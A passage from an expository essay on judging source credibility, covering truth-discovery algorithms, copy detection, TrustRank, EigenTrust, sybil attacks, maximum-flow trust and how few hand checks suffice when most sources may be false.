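The system scored every page and website from which it estimated it had correctly extracted at least five facts, a total of 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. The team tried starting every source at an accuracy of 0.8, and also tried starting each source at the share of its facts that were correct according to Freebase, a public database that Google owned. Starting from Freebase roughly halved the average squared error of the main model's probabilities, from 0.105 to 0.054.

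That result supports beginning with a trusted source less strongly than it appears to, because Freebase also supplied most of the answer key. The team counted a fact as true if Freebase contained it, counted it as false if Freebase had only a different value, and left it out if Freebase had no value. Some of the gain would therefore appear even if the scores had not improved for facts outside Freebase. The rule also marks some true facts as false, such as the name of one of a woman's two children when Freebase lists only the other.

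The team's manual check is more informative. They drew 100 websites at random from those scoring above 0.9, examined ten facts from each, and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. None of the other 15 failed for stating falsehoods. Twelve offered mostly trivial facts, such as that the films on a Hindi film site are in Hindi. Two were off topic, and two had too many extraction errors, with one site failing on two counts. High scores therefore did identify sites that state true facts, though sometimes trivial ones. The team checked low scores less thoroughly. Fifteen gossip sites all scored in the bottom half, although fourteen of them were in the top 15% for PageRank, Google's link-based measure of a page's standing.

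Google closed Freebase in 2016, but the general method has spread. *Snorkel* (2017) applies it to programs that label training data for machine learning, treating each program as a source. Klintberg (2020) described using TruthFinder at the data company Meltwater to merge dozens of conflicting sources into one database. Schlichtkrull's background checks describe a source in text instead of giving it a numerical score.

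### Why agreement cannot say who is right

In their survey, Li and colleagues illustrate the promise of truth discovery with three sources that give the birthplaces of six politicians. Source 2 is right about all six. A majority vote puts Obama's birth in Kenya, because Sources 1 and 3 both give that answer, and produces no winner for Gandhi, because all three sources differ. Truth discovery selects Source 2's answer in both cases.

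No algorithm could get that result from agreement alone. Sources 2 and 3 agree on three politicians, while Source 1 agrees with Source 2 only on Washington and with Source 3 only on Obama. If we swap Sources 2 and 3, and swap Washington and Obama, the pattern of agreement is unchanged. An algorithm that starts the sources equal and uses only the pattern of agreement must therefore give Sources 2 and 3 equal scores. It has no basis for preferring Source 2 on Gandhi, and if it overrules the majority on Obama, it must also overrule it on Washington, where the majority is right. Something else has to favour Source 2, such as a higher starting score.

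For yes-or-no claims, two independent sources that are each 90% accurate agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Two that are each 10% accurate agree just as often, so a builder who sees 82% agreement can't tell from it whether the sources are usually right or usually wrong. The same problem arises for any accuracy p and its complement, 1 − p.

Adding more sources doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose that sources make mistakes independently and that each claim is equally likely to be true or false before any source reports on it. An explanation of the data gives every claim a label and every source an accuracy. Reversing every label and replacing every accuracy *a* with 1 − *a* gives a second explanation, under which each report, and so the whole data set, is exactly as likely. A report that was true under the first explanation, with probability *a*, is false under the second, with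 probability 1 − (1 − *a*) = *a*. With three or more sources that aren't just guessing, enough data will settle everything except which of the two explanations is correct, so the builder can learn which sources are on the same side and how consistent each one is, but not which side is right.

The answer these algorithms reach depends on the accuracy they assign to sources at the start. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) gives a source with accuracy A a vote weight of log(nA ÷ (1 − A)), where n is the number of possible wrong answers. For a yes-or-no claim, n is 1. If every source starts at 0.8, the weight is log 4, which is positive, so claims gain from having more backers. If every source starts at 0.2, the weight is log ¼, which is negative, so each vote counts against the claim it supports and the loop moves toward the opposite answer. If every source starts at 0.5,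 the weight is zero and the scores never change.

A start of 0.8 therefore means trusting every source on the list a little before looking at any of them. The same assumption is built into TruthFinder's formula, where an extra backer can only raise a claim's score. That is probably why Waguih and Berti-Équille could set its starting trust anywhere from 0 to 0.99 without significantly changing the results. Checking some claims by hand would also break the tie.

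The theorems that guarantee good results explicitly assume that the sources' average accuracy is above ½. One theorem cited in *Snorkel* covers n sources that each label a given item with probability p and have average accuracy ᾱ. If ᾱ is above ½, the share of wrong labels after combining them is at most e^(−2np²(ᾱ − ½)²). For 500 sources that label everything and are right 60% of the time on average, the limit is less than one wrong label in 20,000. Because the formula squares the difference from ½, it gives the same value for an average accuracy of 40%, although a vote among those sources would be wrong almost every time. A builder therefore can't use the formula to determine whether the sources' average accuracy is above or below ½.

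Scoring sources by their agreement can work even when most of them are unreliable. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a case in which most of the workers on a paid labelling task are spammers. Majority voting fails there no matter how much data is collected, while an estimator that also estimates each worker's accuracy quickly finds the right labels. People who guess don't consistently agree with anyone, so the careful minority can be identified by their agreement with one another.

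The assumption is also realistic for paid labellers, whose answers are at worst random and not hostile, as *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) notes. We can't assume this of the web in general. Waguih and Berti-Équille simulated 50 sources, 80% of them always wrong and the rest always right. When each question had only a few competing answers, most of the twelve methods did worse than random guessing, choosing the true answer 10% to 40% of the time.

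### Witnesses with no credibility of their own

Philosophers reached much the same result when they examined the coherentist idea that beliefs can support one another. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it very probable, even though each report is weak evidence on its own. Laurence BonJour went further in 1985, arguing that the reports need no individual credibility, because when enough truly independent witnesses agree, the only good explanation is that they are telling the truth.

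Michael Huemer showed in 1997 that BonJour's version fails under the usual reading of "independent". Erik Olsson, and Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in joint work, later developed the probability theory of such cases much further. The core of the argument is short:

1. Suppose that each report has no credibility alone, so that hearing it leaves the claim as probable as it was.
2. Then each witness was as likely to make the report if the claim is false as if it is true.
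3. Suppose also that, given the truth or falsity of the claim, what one witness says has no bearing on what another says.
4. Then the chance that they all make the report is the product of their separate chances, and this product is the same whether the claim is true or false.
5. So their agreement leaves the claim as probable as it was.

If each report provides no evidence on its own, a thousand agreeing reports provide none together. Lewis's version holds only if "little" means more than nothing, but agreement can then be strong evidence. If twenty independent witnesses are each right 55% of the time and all say yes, they raise even odds to about 55 to 1.

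Coherentists can reply by rejecting line 3, as Huemer argued in 2007. Suppose two witnesses face a question with ten possible answers, and both learned the subject from the same teacher. There is a 10% chance that the teacher was excellent, in which case both are always right. Otherwise both are always wrong, and each picks at random among the nine wrong answers. One witness alone is right 10% of the time, which is no better than chance. The chance that they agree on the right answer is 10%, and the chance that they agree on a wrong one is 90% × 1/9 = 10%. Their agreement therefore raises the probability that the answer is right from 10% to 50%, although neither report had any credibility alone.

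The reply is correct, but it relies on knowing that the witnesses are either all reliable or all unreliable, and that unreliable ones scatter their answers. On a yes-or-no question the effect disappears, because two witnesses who are always wrong always agree. Coherentists can also say that the theorem concerns bare reports, whereas a real person's beliefs include much about who is reliable and why. That is a fair defence for people, but it doesn't help a program whose only input is a table of who said what.

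### When wrong answers scatter

A program can infer more from agreement when questions have many possible answers. Dong and colleagues call a source good if it gives the true answer more often than any particular false one. With n equally likely wrong answers, that requires an accuracy above 1 ÷ (1 + n), which is 50% for a yes-or-no question but only 10% when there are nine wrong answers. In the second case, a source that is right only 20% of the time is still useful, because it gives each wrong answer only about 9% of the time. If five such sources independently agree on an answer, the probability that it is true rises from 10% to about 86%.

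The label-swapping trick also stops working when questions have more possible answers. With only two, sources that are always wrong agree as perfectly as sources that are always right, but with ten they mostly disagree with one another, so the pattern of agreement shows which group is which. In the simulation where 80% of sources were always wrong, most methods began to do better than guessing once each question had between four and eight competing answers, depending on how many questions each source covered.

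All this works only if sources that are wrong give different wrong answers. They often give the same one when they repeat a popular misconception or a false story that somebody is promoting. If most of the sources that are wrong about Obama's birthplace say Kenya, the question in effect has two answers again, and treating "Kenya" as correct and "Hawaii" as the mistake explains the data about as well. The method therefore replaces the assumption that most sources beat chance with the assumption that the wrong ones don't share a mistake. The second assumption is often easier to believe, but a builder still has to make it before looking at the data.

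One practical rule is to compare the specific values sources report, not their verdicts. Two sites could easily agree by luck that a town's water is unsafe, but if both report 23 micrograms of lead per litre, they probably both have the measurement, unless one got the number from the other.

### Copied errors

Copying breaks the independence that every calculation so far requires. In 2009, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava proposed a way to detect copying, and their later paper illustrates the problem with five sources that list where five computer scientists work. Source 1 is right every time. Sources 4 and 5 copy from Source 3, and Source 5 adds a mistake.

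| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | MS |
| Dewitt | MSR | MSR | UWisc | UWisc | UWisc |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR |
| Carey | UCI | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | UW | UW | UW |

A vote among the first three sources gets four of the five right and ties on Carey, and Source 1's better record on the others can break the tie. When the two sources that copy Source 3 are added, Source 3's errors win the vote on Dewitt, Carey and Halevy.

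Waguih and Berti-Équille use a smaller version with four sources and four researchers, in which the first source is again right about everyone. Two other sources give the same false employer for Carey and outvote it, so TruthFinder gets Carey wrong. The sources tie on Bernstein and Halevy, and TruthFinder gets both wrong as well, Bernstein by a margin of 0.00001. It is right about one researcher in four. DEPEN, a method that looks for copying, gets three right. But its credibility scores are still poor, since the highest goes to a source with one correct claim out of three rather than to the one that is always right.

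Copy detection relies on the difference between sharing truths and sharing mistakes. Two good sources will share many true answers without any contact, but they will seldom make the same mistake if there are many mistakes to choose from. Suppose two sources are each 80% accurate and every question has ten possible wrong answers. The formulas in *Data Fusion* then give these chances for a single question:

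| The two sources give | If they are independent | If one copies 80% of its answers from the other | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | 0.640 | 0.768 | × 1.2 |
| The same false answer | 0.004 | 0.161 | × 40 |
| Different answers | 0.356 | 0.071 | × 0.2 |

On these figures, Sources 3 and 4 share two true and three false answers, which multiplies the odds of copying by more than 90,000. Sources 1 and 2 share three answers, all true, and differ on two, which makes copying about 14 times less likely. The algorithm then counts only the part of each vote that is probably independent. Copying is harder to detect on yes-or-no claims because there is only one possible wrong answer, so a shared mistake multiplies the odds by about 4 instead of 40.

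Detecting copying requires knowing which answers are false, which is also what the algorithm is meant to determine. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate copying, the truth of claims and the accuracy of sources in turn, over repeated rounds that sometimes never converge. They stress that the search for copying has to begin in the first round. Otherwise a source with many copies may win the early votes, after which it and its copies appear to share only true answers.

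They tested the method on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 books, and checked the results for 100 of those books against their covers. Plain voting got 71% of the author lists right. Allowing for the bookshops' accuracy alone raised this to 79%, allowing for copying alone to 83%, and allowing for both to 87%. A vote among the ten bookshops that others seemed to copy most got only 58% right, so being widely copied was no sign of quality.

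Gains like these may not carry over to other tests. In Waguih and Berti-Équille's version of the bookshop data, with different formatting and scoring, voting reached a precision of 98.0%, and the comparable method that allows for copying reached 98.1%. Across five real data sets, the best method beat voting by about three percentage points on average. Even the ranking of methods is uncertain, because the answer keys usually cover less than a tenth of the questions. In *From Appearance to Essence*, Fang, Sheng and colleagues (2017) found on simulated data that the ranking wasn't entirely correct until the key covered 60% of the questions. They propose ranking methods without a key, by how probable each method's answers make the observed claims. For yes-or-no claims, the label-swapping problem recurs unless the comparison also assumes that sources tend to be right.

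*Knowledge-Based Trust* left copy detection across billions of pages as an open problem because it required too much computation. Careless copying is also easier to catch than deliberate deception. Someone who runs fifty websites could fill them with accurate facts and add the same falsehood about the town's water to each. Good sites also share accurate facts, so the fifty would look like independent good sites, and if the falsehood won the vote, the algorithm would count it as another truth they share.

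## Spreading trust from a chosen set of sources

Trust propagation starts with a few sources that somebody has checked by hand. An algorithm passes credibility from these seeds to other sources along links or ratings. All other sources start with no credibility, so fifty websites under one owner score nothing unless a chain of links from a seed reaches one of them. An agreement score, by contrast, gives each of the fifty a little credibility at the start, so together they can outvote honest sources.

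Starting from a short list of trusted sources fits Chisholm's particularism, which begins with particular cases. The system's builder still has to work out how far trust can spread from those sources before it reaches bad ones, and how much of it an attacker can gain in the process.

### From PageRank to a trust score

PageRank, which Google's founders published in 1998, scores a web page by the pages that link to it, and gives more weight to links from pages that score well themselves. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write the formula like this:

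- r(p) = α × Σ [r(q) ÷ ω(q)] + (1 − α) × (1 ÷ N)

The sum covers every page q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of links on q, and N is the number of pages. The factor α is usually 0.85. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, explain the score with an imaginary surfer. When α is 0.85, the surfer follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends on it.

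The last term gives every page the same small score, much as truth discovery starts every source at 0.8. Anyone who publishes a thousand pages therefore gets that score a thousand times and can link all the pages to one target. To turn PageRank into a trust score, a builder replaces 1 ÷ N with d(p), which is 1 ÷ k for each of k seeds and zero for every other page. The surfer now jumps only to seeds, so a page scores zero if no chain of links leads to it from a seed.

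### TrustRank on seven pages

TrustRank uses this formula to separate reputable pages from web spam, which is pages created to mislead search engines. It relies on what Gyöngyi and colleagues call "approximate isolation", the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Exceptions arise when spammers post links on other people's message boards, or publish something useful, such as copies of software manuals, with hidden links to spam. Spam pages often link to good pages, so a page's links to good pages are weak evidence of its quality.

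The paper's example has four good pages, numbered 1 to 4, and three bad ones, 5 to 7. The links run 1→2, 2→3, 2→4, 3→2, 4→5, 5→6, 5→7 and 6→3. Only the link from page 4 to page 5 leads from good to bad. An expert checks pages 1, 3 and 6 and finds that 1 and 3 are good. A crude algorithm then trusts every page within a certain number of links of those two:

| How far trust travels | Pages trusted | Precision (share of trusted pages that are good) | Recall (share of good pages trusted) |
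|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 1, 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| One link | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Two links | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Three links | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4/5 | 1 |

At three links, trust passes from page 4 to page 5 and precision falls. On the real web nobody knows in advance where to stop, so Gyöngyi and colleagues weaken trust gradually as it spreads. With damping, each link multiplies trust by a factor β below 1, so a page one link from a seed gets β and a page two links away gets β². With splitting, a page divides its trust among its links, on the assumption that people who add hundreds of links choose them less carefully. If one seed has two links, another has three, and both link to the same page, that page gets 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. The PageRank formula already does both, since it multiplies by α to damp trust and divides by ω(q) to split it.

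In the full algorithm, a separate calculation selects pages 2, 4 and 5 as candidate seeds, and the expert rejects page 5. The table compares the resulting scores with ordinary PageRank scores and with the scores when page 2 is the only seed.

| Page | PageRank | Seeds 2 and 4 | Seed 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (good) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (good) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 3 (good) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
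| 4 (good) | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 5 (bad) | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 6 (bad) | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 7 (bad) | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

With seeds 2 and 4, bad page 5 scores higher than good page 3, even though the expert has already judged page 5 bad. TrustRank uses that judgment only to keep page 5 off the seed list, so trust still flows to it from page 4. Removing page 4 from the seeds puts pages 2, 3 and 4 above all the bad ones, although page 4's only fault is one careless link. A seed therefore has to be good and also avoid linking to bad pages. Page 1 scores zero in both cases because nobody links to it, and an honest new site that nobody links to yet would score zero too.

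### TrustRank on 31 million sites

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on everything that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003, several billion pages, which they grouped into 31 million sites. To find useful seeds, they ran PageRank with every link reversed, so that sites from which a surfer could reach much of the web scored highest. Many of the top scorers were spam, because spammers had copied an entire large public web directory. From the top 25,000 sites, the team kept the roughly 7,900 that a major directory listed. They examined the first 1,250 of these by hand and chose 178 as seeds.

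For the test, they ranked all the sites by PageRank, divided the list into 20 groups that each held 5% of the total score, and drew 50 sites from each group. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. Spam made up almost a fifth of the usable sites in PageRank's second-highest group and half of those in its ninth and tenth groups. When they divided the TrustRank list into groups of the same sizes, the top five contained virtually no spam.

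TrustRank helps mostly at the top of its ranking. Accepting only the sites in the first ten TrustRank groups gives a precision of 86%, hardly better than the 82% from accepting every site in the sample, and misses 45% of the good sites. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so they all scored zero and TrustRank could not separate the good ones from the bad.

Gyöngyi acted as the expert, after watching search-company staff identify spam. The test therefore shows that links can extend one person's judgement to millions of sites that the person never saw, but it doesn't show whether that judgement was right. Gyöngyi was also judging whether sites were spam, not whether their claims were true. A newspaper that gets the lead figure wrong would still count as a good site, because it isn't trying to fool a search engine.

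### EigenTrust and its pre-trusted peers

In 2003, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, had applied almost the same formula to file-sharing networks, where users download files from one another and some users (called "peers") offer fakes. Peer i's rating of peer j, s(i, j), is the number of satisfactory downloads minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. Negative totals count as zero, and each peer's ratings are scaled to add up to 1, so nobody gains influence by handing out enormous ratings:

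- c(i, j) = max(s(i, j), 0) ÷ Σ max(s(i, k), 0), summed over all peers k
- new t(j) = (1 − a) × Σ c(i, j) × t(i) + a × p(j), summed over all peers i

Here t is a peer's trust score, and p is 1/n for each of the n seeds and zero for every other peer. Kamvar and colleagues call the seeds "pre-trusted peers" and write that they "are essential to this algorithm", because they break up groups of malicious peers that rate only one another.

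Suppose that at each step 1% of the trust outside such a group flows into it and none flows out. Without seeds (a = 0), the group eventually holds all the trust. If 15% of the trust returns to the seeds at every step, the group's share x satisfies x = 0.85 × [x + 0.01 × (1 − x)], so x is about 5%.

The simulated networks had 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, and varying numbers of malicious ones. When 40% of all peers were malicious and vouched for one another, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Some of the remaining fakes came from good peers, which sent a fake file by mistake 5% of the time.

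Attackers did better when they served some real files. When they did so half the time, 28% of downloads were fakes. They needed fewer real uploads if some peers served only real files and gave all their trust to partners that served only fakes. Getting 5,000 fakes downloaded this way took about 400 real uploads, compared with more than 1,000 when every attacker mixed real files and fakes. The owner of a propaganda site could do the same thing by running an accurate local news site that links to the propaganda site.

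### What false identities add

A sybil is one of many false identities run by a single party to gain influence. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledged that their system is vulnerable to sybils. It sends 10% of downloads to peers with no reputation to give newcomers a chance, so someone who registers thousands of peers could take nearly all of those downloads. They suggested making each newcomer read distorted text from an image, but this test no longer reliably keeps programs out.

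In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman (2007) found a more basic problem and called EigenTrust's claims of resistance false. An attacker creates sybils, trades high ratings with each of them, and rates nobody else. Whenever the surfer reaches the attacker, it moves to a sybil and then back to the attacker. In Traupman's simulated market, one sybil measurably raised the attacker's score, and fifty sybils more than doubled it.

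With α at 0.85, the surfer takes two steps without jumping away with probability 0.85², or 0.7225. One arrival therefore leads to 1 + 0.7225 + 0.7225² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.7225), or about 3.6 visits on average. Hopcroft and Sheldon report that a page can often multiply its PageRank by three or four by exchanging links with one other page and linking nowhere else. An attacker who also links to honest sites needs more sybils, because some of the surfer's steps lead away from the attacker's pages.

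Both sets of simulations can be right. In Kamvar and colleagues' tests, the attackers who served only fakes received hardly any trust from good peers, so multiplying it by 3.6 would still leave them with very little. Traupman's attackers already had some honest reputation to multiply.

Hopcroft and Sheldon fix this by scoring each page on the probability that the surfer reaches it before the next jump, rather than on the time the surfer spends there. A page's own links can't change that probability, so link exchanges no longer help. Sybils then help only if the surfer sometimes jumps straight to them, which never happens when every jump goes to a fixed set of trusted pages. A page can still lower other pages' reputations by removing its links to them, but Hopcroft and Sheldon prove that it can't overtake a page with at least twice its reputation that way.

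### Why the pattern of links is not enough

Since small changes to the formula stop some attacks, one might hope for a formula clever enough to do without seeds. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that there isn't one. Their theorem concerns "symmetric" scores, which depend only on the pattern of links and stay the same if the sites swap names. Unless such a score rates everyone equally, an attacker can use sybils to catch up with a site that used to score higher. The proof needs only one trick, which is to copy the whole network:

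1. Suppose a score depends only on the pattern of links.
2. Suppose that in some network a good site scores higher than an attacker's site.
3. The attacker registers one new site for every site in the network, and copies every link between them.
4. There are now two identical networks with no links between them. Exchanging every site with its copy leaves the overall pattern of links exactly as it was.
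5. So every copy has the same score as its original (from 1 and 4).
6. The copy of the good site therefore ties with the good site, and the attacker owns the copy.

Adding the copies may lower the good site's score, but it lowers the copy's score equally. An attacker who makes 99 copies of the network owns 99 of the 100 sites that share the good site's score. Copying the entire web would be expensive, but the theorem still rules out a guarantee against such attacks, and the link exchange above shows that a much smaller attack already works on PageRank. As with the reversed labels in truth discovery, something from outside has to break the tie.

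Step 4 fails once a seed is named, because exchanging the two networks would put the seed in the wrong one and so change something the score depends on. The copies score zero because no seed links to them.

Traupman describes a fixed list of seeds as symmetric too, because it is the same for every user. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, uses the word only for scores that stay the same when the sites are renamed, such as PageRank with jumps to every page. Prost's usage fits the proof better. But Traupman's attack worked against EigenTrust, which has seeds, so a score isn't safe just because the theorem doesn't apply to it.

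### Trust as flow through pipes

Maximum flow gives a firmer guarantee. In this method, each link is like a pipe with a limited capacity, and a site's score is the most water that could flow to it from a chosen starting point.

Suppose a fact-checking program starts from the town library's website. The library has a pipe of capacity 4 to a university and one of capacity 3 to a newspaper. The university has a pipe of capacity 2 to a blog, and the newspaper has one of capacity 1. The blog can receive 2 + 1 = 3 units of water, so it scores 3. Its owner now creates fifty sybils and connects them to the blog and to one another with pipes of capacity 1,000. Any water that reaches a sybil must first pass through the two pipes into the blog, so neither the blog nor any sybil can score more than 3, however many sybils the owner creates and however they are connected.

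Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) claim in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that maximum flow protects rankings as well as scores. This is true only if the attacker leaves its outgoing links alone. Suppose a rival site scores 4 and receives 3 of those units through the blog. If the blog's owner removes its link to the rival, the rival drops to 1 and the blog, still at 3, overtakes it.

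Stannat and colleagues also point out that every sybil can earn a score. If fifty sybils each score 3, a program that adds up the scores of all the sites making a claim will count 150 from the sybils alone. The program can avoid this by treating the claim as the destination, with a pipe to it from every site that makes the claim. The fifty sybils and the blog can then deliver at most 3 units between them, because all their water comes through the same two pipes.

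*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on a market where AI agents buy services online, using data on 66 million payments worth $6.1 million. Trust spreads from the sellers a buyer already pays to those sellers' other customers, and from them to new sellers. To get into this network, an attacker has to pay honest sellers real money.

Plain maximum flow often gave several sellers the same top score, so the team also tried looser versions. The best version's top-ranked seller was the one the buyer actually tried next for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% when sellers were ranked by number of customers. Manipulating the best version cost simulated attackers 20% of what the targeted buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for the usual method of recommending whatever similar customers bought.

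These figures assume that the attacker controls none of the sellers the buyer already pays, and that payments cost money. A link between websites costs nothing to add, so a builder who wants the same protection has to base pipe capacities on something an attacker can't produce for free.

### How an operator chooses seeds

All these methods give the owner of a seed a lot of power. Suppose the owner of one of TrustRank's 178 seeds removes every link except those to the owner's other sites. Trust that starts at that seed then never leaves the owner's sites, which keep at least 1/178 of all trust, about 174,000 times an equal share among 31 million sites. In Traupman's simulations, sybils created by seed members had on average nine times the reputation of those created by other users. Traupman calls the position an invitation to corruption.

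Gyöngyi and colleagues tried to guard against decay by accepting only sites with a clearly identifiable authority behind them, such as a government body, a university or a company. Such sites are probably less likely to turn into spam. But having an identifiable authority is a poor test of truthfulness, because the Syrian state news that misled a chatbot about war crimes has one too.

Kamvar and colleagues suggest using a network's designers and earliest members as seeds, because they have little motive to wreck what they built. They would keep the list very short and possibly secret, since only the seeds need to know they are on it. Secrecy makes seeds harder to bribe, but it prevents users from objecting to a bad choice. Prost's design for a scientific publishing network uses several sets of seeds and rotates them, which limits how long a corrupt seed can do damage. An operator can also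 let each user choose the seeds.

### Limiting identities instead of naming seeds

Preventing false identities might let an operator do without seeds, but it is hard without a central authority that vouches for identities. John Douceur's paper "The Sybil Attack" (2002), which gave the problem its name, showed that without such an authority nobody can prevent sybil attacks except under unrealistic assumptions. Asking every participant to solve a computing puzzle, for example, limits each party to one identity only if everyone has similar computing power and has to solve the puzzles at the same time. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help either, because an attacker can corrupt the first identities, "thereby undermining the chain of vouchers", as Douceur explains in a passage reproduced in Nethermind's *The Sybil Attack*.

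Prost reviews the practical substitutes. Each of them moves the trust somewhere else:

| Substitute | How it limits sybils | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Costly identities | Every new identity costs a fee, a deposit or some work | Attackers can't afford many more identities than honest newcomers can |
| Vouching with a stake | Members lose reputation if someone they vouched for cheats | The first members were honest, and somebody can recognise cheating |
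| Proof of personhood | Each living person gets one identity, for instance by attending an event in person | The organisers check honestly, and people don't sell their identities |
| Few links from honest users to sybils | An algorithm looks for groups with hardly any links from the rest of the network | Honest users are well connected and rarely link to strangers |

The assumption about few links fails at the edge of a network, where honest users have few connections and look much like sybils. It is also doubtful on the web, where anyone can leave a link in a comment section. Charging for identities burdens honest newcomers too, but Prost argues that other defences depend on it. A user who can register a hundred accounts can get around a limit of ten ratings a day, and can escape a penalty for bad conduct by starting again under a new name.

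Even a perfect system of this kind would show only that a thousand accounts belong to a thousand people, who may all believe the same false story about the water. Ramji and colleagues make the same complaint about credentials for online sellers, which certify a seller's identity but not the quality of the service. Prost's own system combines costly identities, vouching and probation for newcomers, and still computes reputation relative to trusted seeds. It is a design, not yet a working network. In simulations on artificial data, large networks of sybils lost rank, but the rankings of honest accounts also matched their quality less well.

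### Links between news sites

In *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, Burdisso, Sanchez-Cortes and colleagues (2024) spread ratings across the links between news outlets, starting from lists of known reliable and known unreliable ones. Their algorithm gives every other outlet a number, which should be positive if the outlet is reliable and zero or negative if it isn't. The weight of a connection is the share of one outlet's links that go to the other, so if 30 of a site's 100 links go to the BBC, that connection has a weight of 0.3.

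Burdisso and colleagues reason that the more often one outlet links to another, the more likely a random reader is to move from the first to the second, and that outlets usually link to what they cite. On this reasoning, an outlet's own links are evidence about it, whereas TrustRank uses only the links pointing to it. This evidence helps with a new site that nobody links to yet, but it is easier to fake, because a propaganda site can add any number of links to the BBC. Some links are also the opposite of endorsements, as when a fact-checking site links to a hoax it is debunking.

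How well approximate isolation holds for news is partly known. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) estimates where outlets get the stories that they take from elsewhere:

| Outlets taking the story | From reliable outlets | From unreliable outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 60% | 10% |
| Mixed | 43% | 13% |
| Unreliable | 32% | 27% |

Reliable outlets draw on unreliable ones much less than unreliable outlets draw on each other. But one story in ten is still a lot of leakage, and unreliable outlets draw more on reliable outlets than on each other.

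The table also suggests that the signal weakens quickly with distance. If the remaining stories come from mixed outlets and every step back toward a story's origin follows these averages, the chance of reaching an unreliable outlet in one step is 10% from a reliable outlet and 27% from an unreliable one. After three steps, the chances are 13% and 14%, so on these averages a connection that long is almost no evidence of whether an outlet is reliable. The difference would last longer within groups of outlets that mostly copy one another.

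## How much has to be checked by hand

If trust fades within about three links, a builder has to check sources by hand in many parts of the web. TrustRank gives no way to tell how many checks are enough. Results in one branch of learning theory show how few checks are enough when most of the unchecked data may be false.

### When honest sources may be a minority

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) considers a builder who has n data points and assumes only that a fraction α of them are honest, meaning that they are independent samples of whatever the builder wants to learn about. The rest can be anything, and an adversary may even have chosen them after seeing the honest ones.

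If α is one half or less, no method can guarantee the right answer. Suppose half of the sites that report on the town's water give lead readings scattered around 8 micrograms per litre, and the other half give readings scattered the same way around 20. As with reversed labels in truth discovery, nothing in the data shows which half is honest.

The builder can still narrow the answer down to two. Charikar and colleagues call a problem "list-decodable" if an efficient algorithm can return a short list of answers with at least one guaranteed to be approximately right. They prove that about 1/α answers are enough for a broad class of estimation problems, where α is the honest fraction of the data. Liars can shift the answer only a little if they keep their data close to the honest data. If they stray further, their data forms a separate cluster, and only about 1/α clusters can be large enough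 to be the honest one. When the task is to estimate an average and α is at least 0.51, the list needs only one answer.

"Semi-verified learning" adds a few data points that somebody has checked, and the builder uses them to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of checks to grow only with the logarithm of the list's length.

### Ten checks for four groups

Suppose α is one quarter and every source answers the same long list of yes-or-no questions. Up to four groups, each with a quarter of the sources, can then look equally honest, because the members of each group agree with one another. The builder picks ten questions at random, finds the true answers by hand, and discards any group that got one wrong. Suppose also that each wrong group has the right answer to at most half of the questions:

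1. A wrong group passes one random check with probability at most 1/2.
2. It passes all ten with probability at most (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024.
3. So the chance that any of the three wrong groups survives is at most 3/1024, or about 0.3%.

The length of the list of questions doesn't appear in this calculation, so ten checks work as well for a million questions as for a thousand. In general, if there are m groups and each wrong one is right on a share q of the questions, the builder can keep the chance of a wrong survivor below δ with k checks, where

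- k ≥ ln((m − 1) ÷ δ) ÷ ln(1 ÷ q)

With δ at 1%, the builder needs this many checks:

| Share of questions each wrong group gets right | 2 groups (α = 1/2) | 4 groups (α = 1/4) | 100 groups (α = 1/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| 80% | 21 | 26 | 42 |
| 90% | 44 | 55 | 88 |
| 99% | 459 | 568 | 916 |

Going from 2 groups to 100 only doubles the hand-checking, but a group that closely imitates the honest one multiplies it many times. The bottom row fits someone who fills fifty websites with accurate facts and adds a few falsehoods. If a builder fails to catch that group, 99% of the answers will still be right, but a resident who asks about one of the falsehoods will get a wrong answer.

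Honest sources make mistakes too, so a sensible builder would keep the group with the best score instead of discarding groups at their first error. This takes more checks. If the honest group is right 90% of the time and the others 50%, then after ten checks there is up to a 9% chance that another group ties or beats it.

### Rating items with mostly unreliable raters

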